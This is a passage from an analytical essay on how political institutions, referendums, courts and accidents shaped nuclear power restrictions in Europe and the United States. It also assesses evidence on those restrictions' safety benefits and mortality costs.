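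In the French version of the model, the president and the ministries set policy, parliament follows because the parties control their members' careers, and judges barely take part. French opponents have nobody to appeal to, so their arrival changes nothing.

This is a convincing account of how a lawsuit can hurt a company that wins it. The timing is a problem for it, though, because American orders peaked after the supposed loss of commitment. The model also assumes that French ministries would keep supporting nuclear power, which matters because a system with so few checks protects investors only while the people in charge agree with them.

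### Does openness hold up in more countries?

Kolb tested whether political openness affected outcomes, using an index of six items: federalism, a second legislative chamber, referendums, judicial review, the number of parties, and the relationship between government and parliament. Openness made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did once he excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never built a commercial reactor. He thinks this is because governments without reactors can drop their plans cheaply to avoid a quarrel, whatever their constitution. A government that has already invested heavily will resist, so opponents need courts, state governments or referendums to obstruct it.

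In both samples, disagreement among politicians was the best predictor of whether nuclear programmes shrank. Programmes shrank where the major parties split over nuclear power, even if protests were modest.

This evidence has two serious problems. First, Kolb credits the movement with preventing almost every planned reactor that a country failed to build or run, except units that operated and then closed for technical or economic reasons. In the United States, that would include dozens of orders that utilities cancelled mainly because demand had slowed. Second, Kolb and Kitschelt disagree about which countries have open political systems. Kitschelt calls West Germany closed and Sweden open, while Kolb puts West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the relatively closed ones. Kolb treats courts and state governments as points of access for the movement, whereas Kitschelt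 treats them as obstacles to carrying out policy. Both descriptions are fair, so the claim that open systems restrict technology means little unless it specifies the kind of openness.

Kolb found no relationship between countries' dependence on imported energy and the results of their nuclear disputes, which counts against energy supply as a rival explanation. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* points out that countries with their own gas or oil, such as the Netherlands, planned small programmes and could more easily listen to critics. But West Germany and France both imported most of their energy (58 and 75 percent), and their disputes went very differently. Denmark depended on imports more than almost any other country and still refused reactors.

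Public opinion is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The table combines figures from Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* (1995). A positive lead means more people found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than found it worthwhile.

| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead, 1987 (points) | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
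|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | +2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 50% | 66% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 23% | 0% |

(The Swiss leads come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. The British shortfall had little to do with protest, because the industry caused most of its own delays.)

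Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion followed policy. If opinion had driven policy, Belgium and France would have cut back on nuclear power, and Italy and Denmark would have built reactors. People who saw no chance of stopping the reactors stopped thinking of them as a problem, and people who saw their side winning became more confident that it was right.

That fits France and Belgium well. It fits Italy badly, because Italians turned against nuclear power before the government closed the plants, and a nuclear disaster happened between the two surveys. The Danish polls disagree. Kolb reports that the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls in August 1976 that the public was strongly opposed, and dropped nuclear power from his energy programme, but the 1978 survey shows Danes almost evenly divided.

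### France: the street had nowhere to go

About 15,000 people rallied against a planned French nuclear plant in 1971, years before any comparable protest in Germany. In 1974, after the oil embargo, the French government announced a huge building programme. Grossman quotes the programme's slogan, "No oil, no gas, no coal, no choice", in *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power Policies in Europe*.

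The protests centred on Creys-Malville, in south-east France, where the state was building a large fast breeder reactor called Superphénix. Some 20,000 people demonstrated there in July 1976. A year later 40,000 to 60,000 came, fighting broke out with police, and one demonstrator died. The movement never recovered its mass support.

Opponents also filed suits against more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981. France had no atomic energy law setting out safety principles, so judges could consider little beyond whether officials had followed the right procedure. They dismissed most of the cases. In one of the few cases where an administrative court sided with opponents, a higher court reversed the ruling within months.

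The Socialists were the opponents' best hope, but they were divided. After François Mitterrand became president in 1981, he cancelled one bitterly contested project, at Plogoff in Brittany, but continued almost all the others.

Politicians who needed Green votes later did more damage to French nuclear power than the marchers had. In 1997 a new Socialist government that included the Greens announced that it would close Superphénix, 20 years after the battle at the site. In 2015, under a Socialist president, parliament passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50 percent by 2025. The two reactors at Fessenheim closed in 2020. But President Macron announced plans for six new reactors in 2022, and parliament dropped the target in 2023. Delmas and Heiman were right that French policy was unusually steady, but it had become less steady even before they published.

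### Germany: from an occupied field to the last shutdown

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village near the French border. The police removed them, but within days several thousand people reoccupied the site and stayed for most of the year. That March an administrative court withdrew the order that had allowed construction to start while lawsuits were pending, because it did not believe that a delay would cause an electricity shortage. The utility never built the plant.

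West German courts had much stronger legal grounds for stopping plants than French courts did. A 1972 ruling had put safety ahead of promoting nuclear power, and a 1976 amendment required every precaution that science and technology made possible. That requirement was imprecise, so judges decided what it meant. In 1977 they suspended work on several plants, including Brokdorf, near Hamburg, where tens of thousands of people had demonstrated and some had fought the police. The Brokdorf judges said they couldn't tell whether the plant was in the public interest while politicians were contradicting one another about it. This supports Kolb's point that lawsuits work best when political parties are already divided.

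Lawsuits permanently stopped only one West German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before the courts threw out its permit. Otherwise they delayed construction and made officials extremely cautious. The federal and state governments also agreed to license new plants only if the industry had a workable plan for its waste. Regulators issued no construction permits between July 1977 and July 1982. After that, utilities started and finished only three more reactors.

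So far this is the stalemate Kitschelt expected. A new party, which he thought a closed system might produce, broke it. The Greens won seats in the federal parliament in 1983, and the Social Democrats, afraid of losing voters to them, called in 1986 for closing all reactors within ten years. The two parties took office together in 1998. After they negotiated with the utilities, a 2002 law banned new plants and capped how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years.

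In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-liberal coalition extended the operating lifetimes of Germany's reactors by 12 years on average. The extension had been in force for about three months when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within four days Merkel suspended the extension for three months and had the seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth was already out of service.

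The official reactor safety commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. A separate ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and academics, recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. The Greens had already won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine on fixed dates, the last by the end of 2022.

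The three-month moratorium distinguished between old and new reactors, but the law that replaced it only gave the newest plants later closing dates. The law had an unusually broad majority because Merkel's parties had joined the ones that wrote the 2002 law. After Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months, then closed them on 15 April 2023. The coalition that took office in 2025 made no plan to reopen them.

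Fukushima determined the timing of Merkel's decision but can't explain the policy, because she returned to a law that was already nine years old and ended up with closing dates similar to those her opponents had set.

### Sweden: a phase-out that built six reactors

Swedish opponents had a major party on their side from the start. The Centre Party, with its base among farmers, campaigned against nuclear power and led the government from 1976. A 1977 law barred owners from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown they could deal with the waste safely. This law resembled the Californian and German conditions but had a different effect because the Swedish industry could meet it. The utilities drew up a detailed plan for burying used fuel, and the government accepted it in 1979.

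The Social Democrats, then in opposition, supported nuclear power and resisted a referendum. One week after the accident at Three Mile Island, they agreed to hold one. Grossman contrasts this with France and West Germany, where the same accident had little effect on policy.

Daniel Nohrstedt (2005), in *External shocks and policy change*, used the episode to test whether a crisis changes policy by changing what decision-makers believe. He found that party strategy mattered more. The Social Democrats were split over reactors, and holding a referendum after the September 1979 general election would let them keep the subject out of the campaign. On this account, the accident gave politicians a reason to act, but they chose a referendum because of the election's timing.

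When Swedes voted in March 1980, all three options on the ballot promised to end nuclear power eventually.

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Finish all 12 reactors, then phase them out as the economy allows | 18.9% |
| The same, with more public ownership and energy saving | 39.1% |
| Build no more, and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

Sweden's 1980 referendum had no option to keep nuclear power, so the result can't show how many people wanted to keep it. Parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010, but in the meantime the country went from six reactors to twelve.

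Chernobyl is a harder test of the view that accidents drive policy. Three Mile Island, a much smaller accident on another continent, had led to a referendum in Sweden. Chernobyl contaminated Sweden itself, and parliament responded in 1988 by agreeing to close two reactors in 1995 and 1996, but the main parties dropped those dates in 1991. The phase-out was already official policy by 1986, so opponents had less left to demand, and industry and trade unions were worried about the price of power.

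Sweden closed both reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005 after years of complaints from Denmark, but it had already abandoned its 2010 deadline for phasing out nuclear power in 1997. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to lift the ban on new reactors, allowing replacements at existing sites up to a total of ten reactors. Utilities closed four more between 2015 and 2020 because low electricity prices and a special tax made old reactors unprofitable. A new government removed the limits on the number and location of reactors from January 2024, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new plants. By the end of 2025, no company had started building a new reactor.

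### Austria and Italy: a single vote

Austria had finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum on whether to switch it on. He expected a yes vote. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament soon banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and it added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

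Opinion surveys had not shown especially strong opposition to nuclear power, and Kolb regards the result as something of an accident. The conservative opposition took no official position, but most of its leaders publicly argued for a no vote. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people were probably voting on him rather than on nuclear power. He stayed in office after losing and won an absolute majority the following year. The narrow result settled Austrian nuclear policy for almost half a century.

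Italy had three working reactors and more under construction when Chernobyl exploded. In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal three fairly technical provisions on nuclear power, which covered the government's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state utility's right to take part in projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 percent voted to repeal each one. The ballot did not include closing existing plants, but the government took the vote as an instruction to close them. It also declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, and it had shut every reactor by 1990.

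Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to restart the programme in 2008. Opponents collected enough signatures for another referendum, which happened to fall three months after Fukushima. The government suspended its plans and changed the law to try to make the vote unnecessary, but the courts let it go ahead. In June 2011 about 94 percent voted against nuclear power. Turnout was 55 percent, above the 50 percent threshold for the result to count.

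Austria and Switzerland show that a referendum can outweigh every other factor in Kitschelt's scheme. Austria had strong party discipline and a completed plant, but voters still rejected the reactor in a single referendum. Switzerland had a milder experience because its people vote often and on several options, so less depends on any one vote. Swiss voters narrowly rejected restrictions in 1979. In 1990 they accepted a ten-year moratorium but refused, in a separate question on the same ballot, to close existing plants.

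### What did Chernobyl change?

A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout spread across most of Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak used the accident as a natural experiment, counting the protests reported in national newspapers in four countries. The number of protests rose sharply in West Germany, rose a little in France and Switzerland, and did not change in the Netherlands. Turnout in Switzerland, however, increased substantially.

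Differences in radiation don't explain well why France and Germany responded differently to Chernobyl. Some places in France recorded up to 400 times the normal level. On the German side of the Rhine bridge between Kehl and Strasbourg, the authorities kept children off the grass and left lettuces unharvested, while on the French side they declared very similar lettuces harmless. German state governments could contradict the federal government's reassurances, and several did. German opponents were also already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident.

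Protest counts understate the accident's importance in some countries, because people had less reason to march where the government had already backed down. The Dutch government, which faced an election within weeks, immediately postponed its decision on new reactors. The Swiss government put off Kaiseraugst, the country's most controversial project, that October.

Chernobyl also shifted opinion unevenly. Opinion reversed in Italy, but in Germany opponents were already 11 points ahead in 1978 and led by 19 in 1987. The surveys above therefore don't support Grossman's claim that Chernobyl caused a nearly complete reversal of German opinion. Within Sweden, Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that municipalities with more fallout voted more heavily for the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear power grew there mainly among people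 who followed local news closely, so exposure apparently affected opinion through what people read about it.

The broadest claim about the accident comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper covering all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. For each country and year they take the change in the number of operating reactors, then compare the years before Chernobyl with the years after:

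change in reactors = β × (after Chernobyl) + controls + a constant for each country

The coefficient β is the drop in reactors added per country per year, with separate estimates for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and the 19 that were not.

| Version | All countries | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further controls | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 (not significant) |
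| Controlling for income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing each country its own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The first row implies that the average democracy went from adding about two reactors every three years to adding almost none. With the controls included, the drop was three to four times as large in democracies as in other countries.

However, democracies had been building faster, so their growth could fall further. In the controlled estimates, growth fell by about 3.3 to 3.9 times the group's average for the whole period in democracies, and by 2.0 to 2.3 times in the other countries. Measured this way, the gap remains but is much smaller. It also depends on how countries are grouped. South Korea and Taiwan count as non-democracies because the grouping uses their governments in 1985, but both became democratic soon afterwards, and South Korea kept building.

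A more basic weakness is that the design compares outcomes before and after Chernobyl without a control group of unaffected countries, so β also includes the effect of anything else that changed around 1986. A reactor that entered service in 1990 had been ordered in the 1970s, so the drop in new reactors in the late 1980s partly reflects the collapse in orders a decade earlier. France slowed down because it had nearly finished its programme. Makarin and colleagues say that the number of American reactors stopped growing after Chernobyl, but American utilities brought more than a dozen into service in the following years. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor in the decline, which seems more accurate.

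The more original part of the paper examines who made use of the fear. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members voted against nuclear power more often in periods when they received more of this money, but only after Chernobyl, and especially on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, though they were no more likely than others to raise other safety issues. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large.

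Donations don't necessarily buy votes, because companies may give to members who are already changing their minds. Still, these results complicate Schattschneider's street fight analogy, because some of the people who join in from the crowd have a business interest in the outcome and may be better organised than the people who called for help.

Soviet experience also suggests that political access matters more than the accident. The Soviet nuclear programme continued at first after Chernobyl, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then allowed independent organisations and contested elections. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how a new group, Green World, helped bring tens of thousands of people onto Kiev's streets in 1989 and pressed candidates to oppose nuclear power. In 1990 the Ukrainian parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, four years after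 the explosion but within months of the first elections in which opponents could take part.

### Bans, delays and protests that went nowhere

Outright bans mostly came from referendums, as in Austria and Italy, and from coalition governments. Germany banned new reactors in 2002 and Belgium in 2003, both under coalitions that included Greens. Belgium's ban is more surprising because its anti-nuclear movement was weak in the 1970s and the country built more nuclear power than it had planned. In 1986, the year at which Kolb assessed the movement's success, it would have looked like a failure. A Green party with a few percent of the vote can get a ban if a larger party needs its support for a majority and cares less about the issue.

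Courts and state governments delayed nuclear plants in West Germany in the late 1970s and in the United States. They can hold up a licence but rarely have the power to end an industry, so utilities kept trying and kept paying. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) makes the related argument that the autonomy of regional and local governments may partly explain why construction times lengthened in Western countries and stayed short in East Asia.

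France continued its nuclear program despite the protests by leaving decisions to a few people who agreed with one another. Sweden was more conciliatory, promising opponents that nuclear power would end in 30 years but letting the industry finish its reactors first.

Some governments avoided conflict by giving up early. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended an anti-nuclear festival near the proposed site at Carnsore Point in August 1978. In May 1980, the main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power and the energy minister postponed the plant, and the project was never revived. Weak demand for electricity had already stalled the project once, and the state had little invested in it.

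These outcomes don't fit the simple claim that bigger conflicts bring blunter rules. The largest crowds gathered at Malville, where they won nothing, and at Brokdorf, where they won a delay. Austria's milder dispute produced the most complete ban in Europe. The bluntness of a restriction seems to depend more on how the dispute is decided. A court can require a better emergency system, and a regulator can close the oldest plants first. But a referendum usually offers only yes or no, and a small coalition partner wants a result that its voters can recognise.

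### How long the halts lasted

| Measure | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| German pause in construction permits, 1977 | 5 years | Permits resumed for a few plants |
| Ukrainian moratorium, 1990 | 3 of the planned 5 years | Parliament lifted it during an energy shortage |
| Swiss moratorium, 1990 | 10 years, as planned | It expired, and voters refused another in 2003 |
| German suspension of lifetime extensions, March 2011 | About 3 months | A permanent phase-out replaced it |
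| Spanish moratorium, 1983 | 11 years | A 1994 law cancelled the unfinished plants for good |
| Swedish ban on new reactors, 1980 | 30 years | Parliament repealed it by two votes |
| Belgian phase-out law, 2003 | 22 years | Parliament repealed it |
| Austrian ban, 1978 | Still in force at the end of 2025 | |

An end date helps prevent a temporary halt from becoming permanent, but doesn't guarantee it. The Swiss moratorium expired on time, but after Fukushima the government proposed a permanent ban on new plants, which voters approved in 2017. Germany's halt was the shortest on the list, yet it led to the most thorough closure. In Spain, a newly elected Socialist government stopped five reactors already under construction, and the halt lasted so long that finishing them no longer made sense.

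Governments lifted restrictions on nuclear power when energy was short or expensive, or when different parties took power, and hardly ever because of new evidence about reactor safety. The latest reversals followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Belgium first agreed to run its two newest reactors until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Italy's government approved a bill that year to permit new-generation reactors, despite two referendums against nuclear power. The Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban on new plants, and Denmark began a study of small reactors after 40 years without nuclear power. Ursula von der Leyen had been a minister in the German government that voted for the 2011 phase-out. On 10 March 2026, as president of the European Commission, she said that Europe had made a "strategic mistake" in reducing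 nuclear power's share, according to The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*.

Repealing a ban is much quicker than replacing the reactors it closed. By the end of 2025, five of Belgium's seven reactors had shut down under the law that parliament had just repealed. Investors also remember past policy reversals. Nuclear Engineering International's *Shaping the nuclear future* reports that they now look past the current coalition and ask whether support will last into the 2030s and 2040s, when new plants would start to earn money. In Europe, the problem Delmas and Heiman described now affects governments that want reactors as much as it once affected governments that had doubts about them.

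## What did the restrictions achieve, and what did they cost?

One study attributes more than two million early deaths in the United States to the reaction to Three Mile Island. Estimates for other countries are far smaller, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For someone deciding whether to widen a conflict, the useful comparison is between the actual rules and what the AEC, the Joint Committee and the industry would have done if left alone. Supporters of nuclear power often compare the actual rules instead with ideal ones that nobody was offering, which would have caught every real hazard without delaying anything.

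### What outsiders brought to light

The AEC knew more about the dangers than it published. In the mid-1960s it updated its 1957 accident study for larger reactors, found that the worst-case accident would be more severe, and withheld the results. Critics obtained the papers in 1973 by threatening to sue. The hearings on emergency cooling also exposed doubts among the agency's own specialists. The agency already knew about the hazard in both cases, but outsiders made it much harder to ignore.

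Senior officials at the AEC were also very sure of themselves. Devanney's *The Two Lies that Killed Nuclear Power* quotes Herbert Kouts, the agency's head of reactor safety, who told the Associated Press in January 1974 that preliminary results put the odds of a major catastrophe at between one in a billion and one in ten billion per reactor per year. Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened within the world's first 15,000 reactor-years of operation. An official who believed Kouts's figure would have seen little reason to pay for another safety system.

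The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements. To oppose plants like Diablo Canyon and Seabrook credibly, activists had to learn to diagnose each plant's faults and argue regulatory law. After 1979 some of them became regulators, and members of Congress employed scientific advisers who pursued details such as X-rays of bad welds. This opinion piece gives activists too much credit, since the AEC's engineers found the containment problem without them. But the movement did train people who could check the industry's work.

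Public conflict sometimes produced precise measures. In 1988 California officials settled a dispute over the cost of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant by agreeing to pay its owner based on the plant's performance. Consumer advocates objected that this would tempt the owner to put output before safety. The state commission responded by creating an independent committee that could monitor the plant but not give orders. The committee meets all three tests of a well-aimed rule because it addresses a specific risk, costs little, and would be easy to abolish.

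### Training, inspectors and the industry's own police

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had done little about operator training. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, operators needed a high-school education and two years' experience in power plants, only one of them at a nuclear plant. The licensing exam's passing score was 70 percent, and those who barely passed got no extra teaching. Training covered daily routines and minor malfunctions but did not prepare operators for a serious accident.

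After the accident, the NRC hired 146 inspectors and trained them more strictly, and Congress allowed heavier penalties. These changes, along with the better instruments and training in the 1980 action plan, were mostly well targeted because the accident had exposed exactly where the weakness was.

The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the presidential commission on the accident urged them to set their own standards. INPO regularly inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. It rates the plant and reports to the company's executives, but doesn't publish the ratings. It also accredits training programmes. The utilities cooperated out of self-interest, because one company's accident could now ruin everyone's business. According to The Nation, they also wanted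 to prevent harsher government action.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC depended on each other. INPO knew the plant's problems in detail and had criticised its management for years with little result, but it had no power to close the plant. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its top executives soon left.

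The best long record of safety at American plants comes from Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022). He counted the reports that owners must send the NRC when something goes wrong, such as an unplanned shutdown or a failed safety system. A typical reactor filed about five a month in the mid-1980s and has filed about one every three months since 2001. The typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than it had in 1984, so newer reactors replacing older ones can't explain the decline.

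Most of the improvement is probably real, although owners write these reports themselves, so a laxer regulator might receive fewer of them. The Nation says that Congress pressed the NRC to be less strict in the 1990s, and that fines and citations dropped markedly by the end of the decade. It also cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, which counted 14 "near-misses" in 2010. But American reactors also became much more reliable. They produced about 60 percent of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90 percent by 2000, and output is hard to fake. For a fleet of about 100,000 megawatts, that gain equals adding 50 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, running at the old rate.

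Nobody has a good way to separate INPO's effects from those of the formal rules. Both arrived within months of each other and applied to every plant, so there are no unaffected plants to compare them with. Commercial pressure also contributed. From the 1990s some utilities sold reactors to companies that competed in power markets, and Benson finds that reactors had about 17 percent fewer event reports after such a sale. A reasonable guess is that the rules supplied the better equipment and the threat of closure, while INPO and the owners' desire for steady output did more to improve daily operation.

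The Nation cites a 1995 study which found that the new regime had eliminated over 90 percent of the profits owners could expect from continuing to run existing plants. That figure measures the loss to owners and does not account for the value of preventing accidents.

### Did longer reviews make reactors safer?

Linda Cohen argued in 1979 that licensing delays came from real examination of safety questions, but there was then too little operating experience to test whether the examination did any good. Benson, who had almost four decades of reactor operation to study, asked what happened to licensing, and then to safety, when the "uranium triangle" broke up. This was his term for the alliance of utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee, much the same group that Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly.

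He used the NRC's archives to collect the dates of each licensing case, the amendments to each plant's safety reports, and every document that state and county governments filed. The average review lengthened as follows.

| Type of review | Finished before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971 | Under way at the time | Begun afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 14 months | 40 months | 33 months |
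| Operating licence | 21 months | 46 months | 82 months |

Permit reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling wasn't the only cause. The AEC was also rapidly changing its advice to applicants. Its staff issued 36 new guides on plant design and construction in 1973, and the NRC revised 30 guides in 1978.

States filed nothing in 68 percent of construction permit cases. They were much more active once a plant was nearly finished, filing an average of 28 documents per operating licence case. Shoreham, Seabrook and Diablo Canyon attracted by far the most filings. Benson compared reactors whose reviews began in the same year, to remove the general trend towards longer reviews. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's filings (roughly the typical gap between one case and the average) went with an operating licence review about 9 percent longer. For applications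 from 1975 onwards the figure was 31 percent, though that rests on only 43 reactors.

After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, liberal states became the most active in operating licence cases. A state one standard deviation more liberal filed about 0.8 standard deviations more documents, whereas before the ruling there was no clear pattern. This suggests that a state's politics often decided which reactors it opposed, which is a poor way to direct scrutiny to the most dangerous ones.

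Benson then compared the reviews with event reports from 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020. He adjusted for the year, the reactor's age and size, its builders' experience, the type of owner and the state's current politics. He found roughly this relationship:

expected reports ∝ (length of operating licence review)^−0.4

Each 1 percent increase in review time was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reports. The rise in average review time from 21 to 82 months, a factor of 3.9, therefore corresponds to about 42 percent fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58). The exponent stayed between −0.27 and −0.51 under the other assumptions tested.

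Benson found no such link for construction permit reviews, amendments to safety reports, or state participation. State participation was associated with delay but not with safer plants. He suspects that states mainly objected to a plant's location and had no rigorous technical case against it. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer whom Benson quotes, was also modest about outsiders' influence, saying "We were gnats flying around the giant's head."

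The finding on states is weaker than it looks. Even if every kind of delay improved safety equally, a 9 percent longer review should reduce reports by only about 3.5 percent, and 115 reactors are too few to detect an effect that small. States also argued a lot about evacuation, and the benefit of a better evacuation plan wouldn't show up in event reports, because it protects people after an accident but doesn't prevent faults inside the plant.

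Benson does not claim to have shown that longer reviews caused safer operation. His review times include periods when a utility had suspended construction, as happened at Watts Bar in Tennessee, so a long review wasn't always a careful one. Regulators may also have spent longer on badly built plants, which would hide some of the benefit. His method also can't detect improvements that reached all plants at once, such as the new cooling standards.

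There is moderate evidence that the extra examination did some good, but not enough to say whether it was worth the cost. Most event reports concern minor problems, and nobody knows how much a 42 percent drop in them reduces the chance of a meltdown.

### What a missing reactor costs in lives

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had produced the world's nuclear electricity. They used European estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour, which is a billion kilowatt-hours:

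| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 7.15–114 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 0.7–11.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | not given |

Most of these deaths come from air pollution. For each country and year, the calculation is:

deaths prevented = nuclear output × (coal share × coal rate + gas share × gas rate − nuclear rate)

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of capacity, and gas the rest, so coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the replacement power worldwide. On these assumptions, nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. They think 4,900 is too high, since a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. That count may miss later cancers, which are hard to trace to the accident, but even ten times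 their estimate would be far fewer deaths than nuclear power prevented.

Benjamin Sovacool and other critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only alternative to fossil fuels and of choosing the worst figures for coal. The two replied that they had not assumed this and had reported averages with their full ranges. It is fair to assume that fossil fuels would have replaced nuclear power in the past, because renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2 percent of the world's electricity even in 2000–2009. The split between coal and gas is a rougher guess, which matters a great deal because coal kills about ten times as many people as gas per unit of electricity. Kharecha and Hansen's method also leaves out the possibility that people would have used less electricity.

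Their total is the value of the reactors that did run. To estimate the harm from restrictions, we also need to know how many more reactors would have run without them. The table below applies their death rates to 1,000-megawatt American reactors running at 60 percent of capacity.

| Reactors that restrictions supposedly prevented | Deaths a year if coal replaced them | Deaths a year if gas replaced them |
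|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 150 | 14 |
| The eight cancelled reactors that federal records connect to opponents or to California's law | 1,200 | 120 |
| All the nuclear capacity cancelled in 1972–1982, about 110 such reactors | 16,500 | 1,600 |

The true death rates could be about four times higher or lower. But the choice of row changes the answer even more, and that choice depends on how much of the collapse in orders one blames on opponents. The last row certainly overstates their effect, because slower growth in demand would have stopped many of those reactors anyway. The second row probably understates it, partly because it leaves out plants made unaffordable by rules that opponents had won.

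### Closing reactors that already worked

Germany is an easier case, because the reactors existed and could have kept running. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to estimate how each plant would have operated if the government had not closed reactors after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports made up most of the lost output, at a cost of about $12 billion a year.

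Over 70 percent of that cost came from about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The total therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to each life, which these figures imply was roughly $7.6 million. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded from the paper that the closures had killed thousands of people.

In the final version, published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The low end is little more than a quarter of the original figure. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to consider the phase-out worthwhile. This is the best evidence that a restriction on nuclear power was disproportionate.

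Their comparison assumes that the closed reactors would otherwise have stayed open. The law in early 2011 allowed that, but only because Merkel had recently extended the reactors' operating lives, and her opponents had promised to reverse the extension. Under the 2002 law, most of the reactors she closed would have reached their limits within a few years. If her decision is compared with that law instead, much of the cost shifts to the 2002 law, which was passed nine years before Fukushima and was influenced by the anti-nuclear movement.

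Japan's halt was broader. Its 54 reactors had supplied around 30 percent of its electricity. Within about a year of the accident it had stopped all of them for inspection, and only 12 were operating again by February 2024. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) summarises two estimates of the harm. The switch to imported fuel raised electricity prices, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) attribute about 4,500 deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 to the increase, presumably because people heated their homes less. Kharecha and Sato (2019) attribute about 23,000 deaths up to 2017 to the additional air pollution.

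These estimates also depend on what the halt is compared with. Keeping every reactor running in the weeks after the tsunami would have been reckless, and the wrecked ones could not have run. A better-targeted policy would have checked sea walls and backup generators first, then restarted the plants that passed. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi and met waves of similar height, but it stood higher and shut down safely. A shorter, narrower halt could probably have avoided some of the deaths.

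### The claim of two million deaths

The largest estimate comes from Poberejsky and Gex, who calculate that the reaction to Three Mile Island cost 2.26 million lives in the United States between 1979 and 2020. They reach it in several steps:

1. They build a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match the American record before 1979. It has 284 reactors in 2020, while the real country had 96.
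2. They do the same for patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources, which collapsed after 1979. They estimate that about 340 patents are missing.
3. Over the years, each additional patent of this kind went with almost 7 megawatts more capacity in a new reactor. They infer that new reactors could have reached 4,000 megawatts by 2020.
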